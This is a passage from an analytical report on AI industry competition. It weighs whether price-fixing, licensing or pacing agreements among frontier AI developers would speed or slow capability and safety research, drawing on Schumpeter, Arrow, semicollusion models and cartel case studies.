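They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those in front, which is the finding in the paper's title. But when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the effect of position was barely statistically significant, and only if the analysis accounted for each player's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that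 these patterns do not establish cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but it cannot show how much of their risk-taking comes from having a rival, because every participant had one. Unsafe development paid 1.4 units more in each round whatever the opponent did, so a person developing alone would have had some reason to choose it. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, unlike a catastrophe that harms everyone.

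Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models and compared 420 records of their play with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models from Google. In further races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. The results varied with the model and the personality the researchers told it to adopt.

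These differences are weak evidence of how companies would behave, or even of what the language models understood. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its rate of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story around the game, even though the rules and payoffs stayed the same.

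A more useful experiment would have some people develop alone, others race, and others agree on a pace before they start, with the same rewards and dangers for all three groups. Comparing the first two groups would directly measure how much rivalry adds to the pace.

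## Whether monopoly profits speed up or slow down innovation: Schumpeter against Arrow

Economists have argued since the 1940s about how weaker competition affects an industry's research. Joseph Schumpeter thought that large companies with some protection from rivals were responsible for much technical progress. Twenty years later, Kenneth Arrow argued that a company with a secure monopoly has less reason to invent, because it already earns good profits from the old technology.

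Economists usually study this debate to learn how to increase innovation. In AI, faster progress in capabilities may be harmful, while better safety methods are beneficial. Arrow's argument can therefore support collusion, and Schumpeter's can count against it.

### Schumpeter's case for large, protected companies

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter rejected the idea that a market of many small competitors is the ideal. He traced the most conspicuous progress to large firms. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, quotes his "shocking suspicion" that big business had done more to create the modern standard of living than to keep it down.

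A company invents because it hopes to charge more than its costs for a while, and it can't do that if rivals copy the invention at once. Research also costs a lot before it earns anything. Companies that sell at cost have no surplus to spend on it, and they can't be sure of surviving until it pays off. Schumpeter concluded that an economy that makes the best use of its resources at every moment may do worse in the long run than one that never does.

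As Shapiro points out, Schumpeter did not admire entrenched monopolies. He cared most about temporary market power as a reward for success. Shapiro also thinks the argument that large profits are needed to fund research is much weaker now, because companies without them can raise money from venture capitalists and other investors. AI developers have done this on a huge scale. Vipra and Korinek listed Microsoft among OpenAI's investors in 2023 and Alphabet among Anthropic's. If licensees can already pay for research with investors' money, a cartel's profits would add less to research funding than in an industry that investors avoid.

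### Arrow's monopolist

Arrow based his argument on an invention that makes a product cheaper to produce. For example, suppose customers buy *Q* = 100 − *P* units at a price of *P* dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging $80. It sells 20 units, makes $20 on each and earns $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $50, the monopolist lowers its price to $75, sells 25 units and earns $625, so the invention is worth $225 to it.

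Now suppose many companies compete, which keeps the price at their cost of $60, and customers buy 40 units. An outside inventor patents the cheaper method and charges the companies $10 for every unit they make with it. They won't pay more, because they could go back to the old method. The price stays at $60 and the inventor earns $400. If the research costs $300, it is worth doing for the inventor but not for the monopolist.

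About $400 of the monopolist's $625 only replaces what it was already earning, which economists call the replacement effect. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) showed that the order is the same for any cost-cutting invention, large or small. Arrow wrote that monopoly power before the invention "acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation".

But the replacement effect matters less for big inventions. If the new method cut the cost to $10, the monopolist would earn $2,025, a gain of $1,625. The outside inventor would gain $2,025. The difference can never exceed the monopolist's old profit of $400, so the monopolist's gain rises from 56% of the inventor's for the smaller invention to 80% for the larger one.

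Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent for its own market. He considered a temporary monopoly that newcomers could challenge with their own inventions to be closer to the competitive case. Few real markets fit his assumption, but a closed group of AI licensees might, if the law prevented anyone else from training a frontier model.

It is less clear that Arrow's result applies to better products, which are most of what AI developers sell. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist can gain more from a new product than a company that has to compete with the seller of the old one. In the paper's main model, this happens exactly when the new product is the better of the two. The monopolist sells both products and can set their prices together, while a newcomer has to win customers from a rival that can discount the old product. A new frontier model is usually better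 than the last one, so in AI a monopolist could have the stronger incentive to innovate, contrary to Arrow's result.

### A monopolist with something to lose

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that expects a newcomer to get the invention if it doesn't. In the example, a newcomer with a cost of $50 could charge just under $60, take all 40 sales and earn about $400. The monopolist would earn $625 with the invention and nothing without it, so it would pay up to $625 for it, while the newcomer would pay only about $400. The monopolist can offer more because it would keep the price high, whereas the newcomer would have to cut the price to win customers.

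Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this depends on a ban on selling patents. If the newcomer is better at research, it can make the invention and sell it to the monopolist for between $400 and $625. The monopolist still ends up with the invention, but it doesn't need to win the research race.

The outcome of research is also uncertain. If the newcomer fails and the monopolist succeeds, the monopolist has only replaced its own profits, as in Arrow's case. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, found that with this uncertainty the established company wins the patent less than half the time.

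A simplified calculation combines the arguments. Let *q* be the probability that the newcomer gets the invention if the monopolist does nothing. Without the invention, the monopolist expects to earn $400 × (1 − *q*), so the invention is worth $225 + $400*q* to the monopolist. This value is Arrow's $225 when there is no possible newcomer (*q* = 0) and Gilbert and Newbery's $625 when a newcomer is certain to succeed (*q* = 1). The monopolist outbids the newcomer only if *q* is above about 44%.

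### Why a cartel member may gain even less

Companies in a cartel keep separate profits, so none of them has a monopolist's incentives. Suppose three companies agree to sell a third of the monopolist's 20 units each. If one of them discovers the cheaper method but has to stay within its quota of 6⅔ units, it saves $10 per unit and gains only about $67.

| Who could have the invention | Profit without it | Profit with it | Value of the invention |
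|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist with no possible newcomer | $400 | $625 | $225 |
| Outside inventor selling to a competitive industry | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Monopolist that would otherwise lose its market to a newcomer | $0 | $625 | $625 |
| Member of a three-company cartel with a fixed quota | $133 | $200 | $67 |

A cartel member would therefore turn down research that cost $100, unless it could charge the other two for using the result. All three together would gain $225 if they shared the method and raised their output to 25 units. A cartel with strict quotas can discourage research even more than a monopoly does. Under what economists call semicollusion, the companies would fix only the price and could still win customers with better products, so each might have much more to gain from research.

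### Attempts to reconcile the two

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued that Schumpeter and Arrow could both be right, at different levels of competition. They compared British companies' patents in the United States with the amount of competition in their industries. As competition increased, patenting first rose and then fell, forming an inverted U on a graph.

Aghion and colleagues explain the shape by how close rivals are in technology. When two companies have equally good technology, strong competition leaves them little profit, so each has a lot to gain by getting ahead. A company that is far behind has less to gain, because catching up only lets it share the market with a strong rival, and stronger competition makes that share worth less. More competition therefore encourages close rivals to innovate and discourages laggards. It also makes close rivalry less common, so beyond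 some point more competition reduces innovation overall.

Frontier AI developers look like close rivals, since Amodei estimates that they are often only months apart. On this account, less competition would slow the leaders down, because none of them would need to get ahead of the others. Less competition could also encourage a trailing licensee to catch up, because it could expect a comfortable share of a protected market.

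Shapiro doubts that the inverted U says much about mergers or cartels. In the theory behind it, he argues, "more competition" usually means that rivals copy an invention faster. Fast copying does discourage research, but breaking up a cartel doesn't make anything easier to copy. He prefers to ask three questions about any change in a market:

- Can a company win or protect profitable sales by offering customers something better? He calls this contestability.
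- Can it keep enough of the benefit from its invention, or will rivals copy it? This is appropriability.
- Does the change bring together skills or assets that produce more when combined? These are synergies.

Arrow's monopolist does little research because its sales aren't contestable, meaning it keeps them whether or not it invents. Schumpeter's innovator needs the hope of large sales and some protection from copying. Shapiro considers the two views compatible.

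Shapiro uses the questions to criticise the Federal Trade Commission's 2004 decision not to challenge the completed merger of Genzyme and Novazyme. They were the only companies developing enzyme replacement treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The commission's chairman cited the lack of any general link between competition and innovation. Shapiro would have presumed that a merger between the only two research rivals slows research, unless the companies could show that it made research more rewarding or more productive.

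If the aim were more research, an agreement among licensees to divide up customers would do badly on all three questions. A licensee with a better model could no longer win customers from the others, inventions would be no harder to copy, and the research teams would stay separate. If the licensees instead fixed prices but left customers free to switch, a better model would still attract customers, so the market would remain contestable.

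### Research in cartels that courts uncovered

The most direct evidence on collusion comes from *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation* (Kang, 2025), which covers 461 cartels outside finance that US authorities discovered between 1975 and 2016. Kang compared the colluding companies with companies in neighbouring markets, from four years before each cartel formed to four years after.

The colluders' patent applications rose by 28% relative to the others, or about 13 extra patents a year for each company. Their heavily cited patents rose by 20%, and they patented in 16% more technical fields. Among companies listed on the stock market, research spending rose by 16%, or about $76 million a year each. Members of the vitamin cartel of 1988–1999, which raised some prices by as much as 100%, also filed many more vitamin patents while it lasted, then returned to the usual level.

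The increase came mainly from cartels with a large share of their industry, and from industries in which patenting was common or growing quickly. Weak cartels showed no clear effect. These results fit Schumpeter's argument but contradict a common view among economists. *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (Baker, 2007) quotes Massimo Motta's textbook, in which he concluded that a cartel is worse than a competitive market because it "fails to stimulate dynamic efficiency".

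Kang also tried to find out why colluding companies patented more. When a cartel raises prices, companies outside it in the same market can charge more too, so they receive some of the extra money without the assurance of an agreement. Their patenting rose by about 6%. Kang infers that extra money explains at least a quarter of the colluders' increase. Up to three quarters may come from managers' confidence that future inventions will be profitable.

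Kang accepts that the results don't establish cause and effect. Companies choose whether to form cartels, and those that expect a boom in their industry might both fix prices and expand research. The drop in patents after a cartel ended was gradual, and in the main comparison it was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The finding that research grew most at companies short of outside finance is based on only 19 companies.

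Patents can also serve a cartel. Kovacic, Marshall and Meurer studied chemical companies that had taken part in at least 30 cartels over three decades, and they think these companies probably used patents to help manage their agreements. They describe how patents could help members monitor one another's output and prices, or deter newcomers by surrounding a product with many claims. Some of the extra patents in Kang's data may be of this kind. But research spending and the number of inventors at the colluding companies also rose. Chemical companies were also among those that pulled Kang's average down, so their patents are unlikely to explain the increase.

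*Paying Off the Competition*, a study of medicines, found the opposite of what Kang found. Makers of established drugs sometimes pay a would-be competitor to delay its cheaper version. When these deals became legally risky, the established companies did more research, and its results were more important scientifically and commercially, while new entrants did less research.

The two findings may be compatible. A deal that delays a competitor protects a company's sales whether or not it invents anything, which makes its position more like that of Arrow's monopolist. Members of a price cartel may still have to worry about one another's inventions. If this explanation is right, licensees would do less research when they were protected from newcomers and more when they fixed prices among themselves. A closed licence combined with a price agreement would have both effects, and neither study shows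 which would be larger.

### Old companies and newcomers

The makers of hard disk drives often behaved as Arrow would have expected. Their industry went through five generations of disks, which shrank from 14 inches across to 2.5. A draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013) shows that only about half of the established companies ever moved to a new size, and those that did moved about two years after the newcomers.

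To find out why, Igami modeled the industry using data on prices, sales and companies' decisions between 1981 and 1998. He then simulated companies that ignored one incentive at a time. In the published version (Igami, 2017), he found that the replacement effect explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established companies and newcomers. The established companies innovated less even though they had lower innovation costs and strong reasons to get ahead of new rivals.

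This is good evidence that the replacement effect can be large in a fast-moving, high-technology industry. It doesn't measure the effect of collusion, because the industry had 178 companies over 23 years and was fairly competitive. Newcomers kept the industry innovating while older companies hesitated. A closed licence would exclude their equivalents in AI, leaving only the hesitant companies. In the draft's simulations, a ban on foreign products also slowed innovation.

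The Bell System, which dominated American telephone service, offers evidence for both sides. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser while the company had the kind of security that Schumpeter thought useful. But Bell refused to license patents to competitors. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to let anyone use its existing patents for free and to stay out of other industries.

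Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies. The settlement, which freed 7,820 patents, led to a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's work, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier summary, Watzinger and colleagues (2017) put the increase at 17% over the first five years. Young companies, small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two thirds of the increase.

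In telecommunications, access to the patents made little difference because Bell still controlled the customers. Its local telephone companies bought equipment from its own factories and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A rule that forced AI licensees to share their inventions might fail in the same way if newcomers still couldn't get a licence. The Bell case suggests that newcomers would produce more inventions of their own if they could use the shared ones. Gan finds that full publication would slow the race, but the model has no newcomers and so omits this effect.

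### When the invention does harm

Arrow worried that even a competitive industry would do too little research. In the original example, customers would gain $450 if the price fell to the new cost of $50, but the inventor can earn only $400. So some research that is worth its cost to society would never happen. This reasoning assumes that the invention harms nobody.

Suppose instead that using the invention causes $500 of damage to people who neither make nor buy the product, and that nobody has to compensate them. The research costs $300. In a competitive industry, the inventor does the research because it makes $100 after paying for it, and the public suffers the damage. Arrow's monopolist would gain only $225 before paying for the research, so the replacement effect protects the public by making the research unprofitable.

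This protection is expensive. The value customers get from the product, beyond what they pay for it, is $800 in the competitive industry and $200 under the monopoly. Adding everything up:

| Arrangement | Customers | Companies and inventor | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, with the invention | $800 | $100 | −$500 | $400 |
| Monopoly, without the invention | $200 | $400 | $0 | $600 |
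| Competition, with a rule against the invention | $800 | $0 | $0 | $800 |

The monopoly is better for society than unrestricted competition if the damage is more than $300. But a rule against the invention is better than the monopoly, because it prevents the damage without making customers pay $80 for something that costs $60. Collusion on price is at best a substitute for such a rule where governments can't make or enforce one.

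Safety research complicates the picture, because there the public wants more innovation. The old debate then leads to four possible results:

| If collusion has this effect on research | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| It weakens the incentive, as Arrow argued | Slower, which may reduce danger | Slower, which increases danger |
| It provides money and security, as Schumpeter argued | Faster, which may increase danger | Faster, which reduces danger |

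Arrow could be right about capability research and Schumpeter about safety research, or the reverse. Collusion would do the most good if it slowed capability research, as Arrow's argument implies, and sped up safety research, as Schumpeter's implies. It would do the most harm if these effects were reversed.

### Which effect is stronger for capability

Arrow's argument applies best to licensees that have divided up their customers and face no newcomers or foreign rivals. Each would have little to gain from a better model, and managers who wanted to avoid effort and risk would have another reason to delay developing one.

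The replacement effect gets weaker, however, as the profits from the new product grow. If the next model would earn a licensee ten times its present profits, losing those present profits would reduce the licensee's gain by only a tenth. A system that could do most of the work people now do might earn far more than that. Concern for existing profits is therefore more likely to delay a routine upgrade than the leap in capability that safety advocates fear most.

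Outsiders weaken it further. In the example, the invention is worth 225 + 400*q* dollars to the monopolist, where *q* is the chance it sees that a newcomer would otherwise take its market. If the invention were available for $300, the monopolist would refuse it if *q* were zero but accept it if *q* were above 19%. A licence does not lower that chance if the challenger is a foreign developer outside the licensing system.

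Pre-emption is worthwhile only if the winner can keep the invention to itself. If a foreign developer could quickly copy a new model's abilities by distillation, the licensee would spend its $300 and still face the competitor. Fast copying might discourage the research, but it would also give more people access to the new capability, so most people worried about safety would not welcome it as a solution.

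Evidence from real cartels gives little reason to expect that price fixing would slow AI progress. The effect Kang found was strongest in fast-growing industries with a lot of patenting, and AI resembles those more than it resembles cement or paper. If licensees fixed prices but remained free to compete in research, capability progress would more likely speed up than slow down. This is only a moderately confident guess, because the colluding companies Kang studied may have been unusual to begin with. Anyone who wants slower progress would do better to limit it directly than to rely on high prices to reduce developers' effort.

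### Which effect is stronger for safety research

Some safety work, such as research that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files, makes a product more attractive. Arrow's argument applies to this work much as it does to capability work, because a licensee gains less from improving its product if customers can't leave.

Other research mainly prevents disasters. It protects existing profits instead of replacing them, so a profitable company has more reason to pay for it. Suppose a disaster would end the whole business, and the research would cut the chance of it from 10% to 5%. That is worth $20 to the monopolist earning $400, but nothing to competing companies that make no profit. Schumpeter's argument accounts for this advantage of secure profits better than Arrow's does.

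The advantage is small if most of the harm falls on other people. If the same disaster would cost the public $10,000, the research is worth $500 to the public but only $20 to the monopolist. In the three-company cartel, where a disaster at any company would ruin them all, each member would count only its own third of the $20, or about $7. The members could agree to share the cost of the research, but they would spend no more than $20 between them. Larger profits would raise the amount companies are willing to spend, and making them pay for the harm they cause would raise it much more.

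Safety findings are also easy to copy. Arrow explained that a company rarely earns much from basic research unless it stops others from using the results, and that keeping the results secret makes everyone's research less productive. A developer that discovers why models deceive people could give the finding away and earn little from it, or keep it secret while its rivals' models stay dangerous. Licensees that pooled their findings would avoid this problem, and Shapiro allows that a merger can increase research for a similar reason. But licensees could pool findings without fixing prices. Arrow proposed having governments and other nonprofit bodies finance the research.

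Vipra and Korinek saw possible safety benefits in market concentration, but they still wanted regulators to keep the market contestable and to set quality standards that include safety. Shapiro's reasoning suggests that contestability would encourage capability research, along with any safety work that customers notice. The safety standards would then have to offset the added risk from faster capability research.

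None of the studies of cartels, disk drives, medicines or telephones separates safety research from other research. In Kang's explanation of the cartel results, up to three quarters of the extra patenting may have come from managers' confidence that they could profit from future inventions. That confidence would probably do little for research into risks that customers never see, because such research produces nothing to sell. Collusion could support this research only through the extra profits, which managers could spend on capability instead.

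## What happens when rivals agree on some things and compete on others

The price-fixing companies that Kang studied did more research than similar companies, perhaps because they competed through research instead of price, as companies can under semicollusion. Licensees could likewise agree on subscription prices and still race to build the best model.

### Why fixed prices can make rivals fight harder

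Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, explain why companies may agree on prices but not on investment. If a price agreement fails, each company can change its price quickly. Investment takes much longer, and rivals often see it only after a delay. A company that had agreed to invest less would be in a weak position if the agreement failed, and might need years to recover. AI developers have the same problem, since they can't build a data centre or train a frontier model quickly.

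A price agreement also makes each customer worth more. Suppose licensees charge $20 a month for a subscription that costs $18 to supply, so a customer won from a rival adds $2 a month in profit. If they all raise the price to $24, the same customer adds $6, and each licensee can afford to spend three times as much to win that customer.

*Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009) gives a simple formula for advertising spending. If companies win sales according to their share of the industry's advertising, each spends (1/*N* − 1/*N*²) × *e* × (*P* − *C*) × *S*, where *N* is the number of companies, *e* is how strongly sales respond to advertising, *P* − *C* is the profit on each sale and *S* is the size of the market. Spending therefore rises in proportion to the profit on each sale. British refrigerator makers behaved much like this. Advertising cost them 3.5–4% of sales revenue in 1958, when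 they colluded on prices, and 1.1% ten years later, when they competed on prices.

Investment can also win a company a better deal inside the cartel. In Fershtman and Muller's model, companies keep bargaining over the price and their market shares. A company with more capacity, technical skill or customer loyalty would do better than the others if the talks failed, so it can demand a larger share. Each company therefore keeps investing to strengthen its bargaining position, even though they all gain from the high price.

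### When the rivalry costs more than the collusion earns

This investment can use up everything the companies gain by fixing prices. *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (Fershtman and Gandal, 1994) shows this with two companies that build capacity and then set a price. If they collude on the price, they divide sales in proportion to capacity. Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units at a price of *P* dollars, each unit of capacity costs $20, and there are no other production costs.

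| | Compete on price and capacity | Fix the price, compete on capacity | Agree on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $46.67 | $50 | $60 |
| Capacity of each company | 26.7 | 31.3 | 20 |
| Sales of each company | 26.7 | 25 | 20 |
| Profit of each company | $711 | $625 | $800 |

The two companies that fix only the price charge more than competitors would, but they earn 12% less because a fifth of their capacity goes unused. They would do better to promise not to collude, but neither could believe the promise, because once they have paid for the capacity, a price of $50 earns them the most money.

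Fershtman and Gandal also let the companies compete on research that cuts production costs. Companies that expect to collude on sales always do more of this research than companies that expect to compete on them. The ratio of the two amounts is (9λ − 4)/(8λ − 4), where λ measures how expensive research is. If λ is 1.2, the colluders do 21% more research and earn 16% less profit. If λ is 2, they do 17% more research and earn 9% more profit. The contest is more wasteful when research is cheap because each company does so much of it.

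In *Advantageous Semi‐Collusion*, Brod and Shivakumar (1999) add spillovers, meaning that one company's research also lowers its rival's costs. If the products differ somewhat and the spillovers are large enough, the companies gain from colluding on price, because the additional research helps both. Customers can gain too if the lower costs reduce prices more than collusion raises them. At other levels of differentiation and spillovers, both the companies and their customers lose.

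Collusion on sales does not always lead to more research. Steen and Sørgard describe a model in which research often fails and a company that succeeds alone wins the whole market. In that model, companies that collude on sales may do less research than companies that compete. Frontier AI research is also uncertain, but developers have lately succeeded so regularly that this exception seems less relevant to them.

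### Norwegian cement

Norwegian cement makers fixed prices but competed on capacity, and because their cartel was legal, they left good records. From 1923 a joint sales office sold their cement and divided the home market according to each company's capacity. Röller and Steen (2005), in *On the Workings of a Cartel*, report that production grew by 150% between 1955 and 1968, while Norwegian consumption grew by only 50%. By 1968 the companies exported about 828,000 tonnes a year. In the late 1960s they sold over 40% of their output abroad, for less than the extra cement cost to make.

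*Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market* (Steen and Sørgard, 1996) tested whether the quotas caused the expansion. If the companies had also colluded on capacity, growth in the home market would have drawn cement away from exports. If each company was adding capacity to win a larger quota, growth in the home market would have led to more capacity and therefore more exports. Exports did rise with the home market in 1956–1967. The paper found no such effect before the Second World War, when the home market was small and a larger quota was worth less.

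Until the mid-1950s, the companies also needed the government's permission to expand, because Norway rationed imported equipment after the war. The surplus appeared once the rationing ended. This suggests that a price cartel doesn't have to cause a race if someone else limits what the companies can build.

The cement makers merged into a monopoly in 1968. Röller and Steen estimate that by then the cartel had become so wasteful that the merger made Norway better off, although competition would have been better still. The case is good evidence that companies can fix prices for decades and still compete fiercely on investment, but weaker evidence about research, because more cement capacity doesn't produce better cement. Still, a wider sample fits the same pattern. According to Steen and Sørgard's survey, companies that the European Commission fined for colluding on prices between 1983 and 2004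 spent more on research while their cartels lasted.

A data centre is AI's closest equivalent to a cement kiln. If licensees divided customers among themselves according to how much computing power each had, each would have a reason to buy more chips than it needed to serve its share. The cement makers had to sell their surplus at a loss, but AI developers could use idle chips to train stronger models.

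### Who would get the cartel's profits

Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how a price agreement would affect the AI race, although Gan does not model a cartel. A racing developer waits another month only if the delay reduces the danger by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. The prize share, π, depends on how the industry divides its profits:

π = Π/(Π + *NB*)

Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and *B* is the value of the business that each developer keeps whether or not it leads. With three developers and Gan's values for *r* and κ, the monthly hurdle is 0.75% + 15% × π.

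Suppose *B* is $100 billion and Π is $300 billion. The industry is then worth $600 billion and π is 50%, as in Gan's main scenario. Now suppose a price agreement adds another $600 billion in profits. If customers still choose the best model, most of this money may go to the leader. If the companies have settled on equal shares that don't depend on whose model is best, each gets $200 billion. Gan calculates the pace and the risk for the values of π that result:

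| Who gets the extra profits | Π | *B* | π | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no cartel) | $300 billion | $100 billion | 50% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| The leader | $900 billion | $100 billion | 75% | 12% | 95% | 81% |
| All three equally | $300 billion | $300 billion | 25% | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |

The same $600 billion can therefore speed up the race or slow it down, depending on how it is divided. If half went to the leader and the companies shared the rest equally, π would stay at 50% and the pace would not change. Larger profits give a developer more to lose in a catastrophe, but they raise the loss from waiting by the same proportion.

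An agreement to divide up customers would also reduce κ, the advantage of a head start, because a better model wins little business if nobody can switch to it. Halving κ lowers the hurdle as much as halving π does, and developers again spend only about 8% of their compute on capability research.

So an agreement on price alone would probably speed up capability research, while an agreement that also fixed each company's share would slow it. But equal shares may be hard to preserve. A licensee with a much better model would earn more than the others if the agreement collapsed, so by Fershtman and Muller's reasoning it could demand a larger share. If the companies expected such a demand to succeed, each would race to build the better model so that it could make the demand itself.

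The numbers are illustrative and depend on κ staying fixed while π changes. The formula also leaves out what companies could do with money from a cartel before the race ends. If they spent it on chips, stronger AI could arrive sooner even with equal shares.

### If they agree on pace instead

A limit on pace would restrict the research that worries safety advocates, so the companies couldn't shift their rivalry into it as they could if they fixed prices instead. They would still compete on everything the limit didn't cover. Gan points out that a common rule leaves more compute for serving customers at any given level of capability. The companies might use that compute to offer lower prices or better service.

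Developers could also compete to buy chips to use once the limit ended. Because compute keeps doubling every six months in Gan's model, they would have four times as much after a year's pause. If they put the same share of it into research, they would then progress about twice as fast as when they stopped. If rivalry led them to buy chips even faster, they would lose more of the time gained by pausing. A limit that also covered total compute would prevent this, just as rationing once held back the cement makers.

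A price cartel could eventually lead to a pacing agreement. If research used up the profits from high prices, the licensees would have a commercial reason to limit research as well. Steen and Sørgard report on a study of 12 Japanese industries with export cartels, all of which set minimum prices. Only four of the cartels performed well, and three of those four also restricted quantity or capacity. AI companies might therefore slow down together to protect their profits, but the slowdown would last only as long as it suited them.

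### Why agreeing on safety effort can reduce it

Letting licensees agree on how much safety work to do could reduce that work, even though it seems the most obvious way to increase it. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, found that such agreements can reduce investment in sustainability. In their model, two companies decide how much to invest in sustainability and then how much to produce, and customers will pay more for sustainable products, such as meat from better-treated animals.

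The table gives results for products that are fairly close substitutes and investment that is moderately expensive (γ = 0.5 and *r* = 2 in the paper's notation). The case in which rivals compete on both matters is set to 100.

| What the companies agree on | Investment in sustainability | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Output only | 123 | 76 |
| Sustainability and output | 74 | 62 |
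| Sustainability only | 70 | 88 |

Companies that agree only on sustainability therefore invest the least, and those that agree only on output invest the most. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. When one company makes its product more sustainable, it takes sales from the other. A company that decides alone ignores the other's loss. Companies that decide together count it, so both invest less.
2. If they still compete on output, a company with a better product also produces more of it, which hurts the other company further. Companies that agree only on sustainability take this into account and invest even less than those that agree on everything.
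3. Under an output agreement, each company sells less than it would like to at the high price, so any additional sale it is allowed to make is very profitable.
4. A company with a better product gets a larger part of the agreed output. If each still chooses its own investment, both invest heavily to win those profitable sales.

Customers usually lose from an output agreement despite the better products, because they pay more and buy less. They gain only if the products are close substitutes and investment is cheap. A follow-up paper, *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, extends the model to investments that also change production costs, and finds that the agreements that help customers are unprofitable for the companies. The order of decisions also matters. Schinkel and Spiegel cite an earlier model in which companies choose prices and environmental investment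 at the same time, and a cartel invests less.

In AI, the result applies to safety work that customers notice and will pay for, such as preventing an agent from deleting their files. If licensees agreed on how much effort to put into this work, they would probably choose a low level, as the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning. The result doesn't apply to work on risks that customers ignore, because companies in the model invest only in what customers will pay for. They would invest nothing in this work under any of the four arrangements.

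A minimum standard also differs from a jointly chosen level. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling inefficient models, having found that they would still compete on price and washing performance. A similar agreement among AI developers could raise the effort of the least careful company if the minimum was high enough to matter and the others remained free to exceed it.

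### How far safety findings spread

Joint decisions have the opposite effect on research that helps a rival. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin showed this in 1988 with a model of two companies that do research to cut their costs and then compete on output. In the model, as Steen and Sørgard set it out, research that cuts one company's own cost by $1 also cuts the other's by β dollars. Each company's output rises in proportion to twice the cut in its own cost minus the cut in its rival's. The researching company therefore gains in proportion to 2 − β, and its rival gains in proportion to 2β − 1.

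The rival loses if β is below one half and gains if it is above. A company deciding alone considers only its own 2 − β, while companies deciding together consider the sum, 1 + β. Joint decisions therefore lead to less research if β is below one half and more if it is above. In an example with moderately expensive research, companies that decide together do 40% less research than companies that decide separately when β is 0.2, and 78% more when β is 0.8. Schinkel and Spiegel find a similar reversal when one company's investment also makes customers willing to pay more for its rival's product.

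No one seems to have measured how much AI safety findings spill over to rivals, and the amount probably varies a lot. Any developer could use a published method for detecting deception in models, so β may be high for that kind of research. Rivals would learn much less about their own models from three months of testing on one company's model. A company can also keep its findings secret, which lowers β even for methods that would work on any developer's models.

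A catastrophe at one developer could ruin them all, so safety work on the worst risks can help rivals even if no findings spread. Developers that decided together would therefore have good reason to do more of this work, even if β were low.

Sharing findings without agreeing on effort could reduce the amount of research companies do. Steen and Sørgard describe a comparison of several kinds of research cooperation, in which companies did the least research when they shared every result but each chose its own effort, because each hoped to use the others' work. They typically did the most when they shared results and also set their effort together. Licensees that pool their safety findings may therefore also need to agree on a minimum level of effort.

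Joint research can also make price fixing easier. A company would have more reason to keep its prices high if undercutting the others would end both the high prices and its place in the research partnership. Licensees that cooperated on safety for good reasons could therefore find it easier to overcharge.

| Agreement | Predicted effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Price, with customers free to switch | Faster capability research and more of the safety work that customers notice | The leader gets most of the extra profit, and research succeeds fairly reliably |
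| Price, with fixed market shares | Slower capability research and less of the safety work that customers notice | The shares stay the same when one company pulls ahead |
| Pace | Slower capability research, with more rivalry over price, service and chips | The limit binds every developer, and companies can't stockpile chips to catch up later |
| A joint level of safety effort that customers pay for | Less safety effort | The effort mainly takes customers from rivals |
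| A joint level of research into shared dangers | More safety research | Rivals can use much of what each company learns, or a disaster at one would ruin them all |
| A minimum level of safety effort | More effort by the least careful companies | The minimum is above what they already do, and the others may exceed it |
| Sharing of safety findings alone | Less research by each company, though all can use the results | Each company relies on the others' work |

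## Whether protected profits are spent on safety

People who expect the profits from a price agreement to make AI safer rely on two effects. Profits let managers pay for tests and researchers that a struggling company would cut. Profits can also give managers a motive to do so. If a company earns these profits only while it holds a licence, and could lose the licence over a disaster, a more profitable company has more to lose.

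Having money for safety is weak evidence that developers would spend it that way, because managers could spend it on chips or dividends. The argument that protected profits give developers a motive to invest in safety is stronger, and economists have tested it mainly on banks.

### What a company has to lose

An American bank needs a charter, or licence, to do business. When the law limits competition, the charter is valuable because the bank can expect years of comfortable profits. The owners lose that value if the bank fails, which gives them a reason to avoid risk. Deposit insurance encourages risk, because insured depositors have little reason to care what a bank does with their money. Its owners can make risky loans, keep the gains and leave the insurer with much of the loss.

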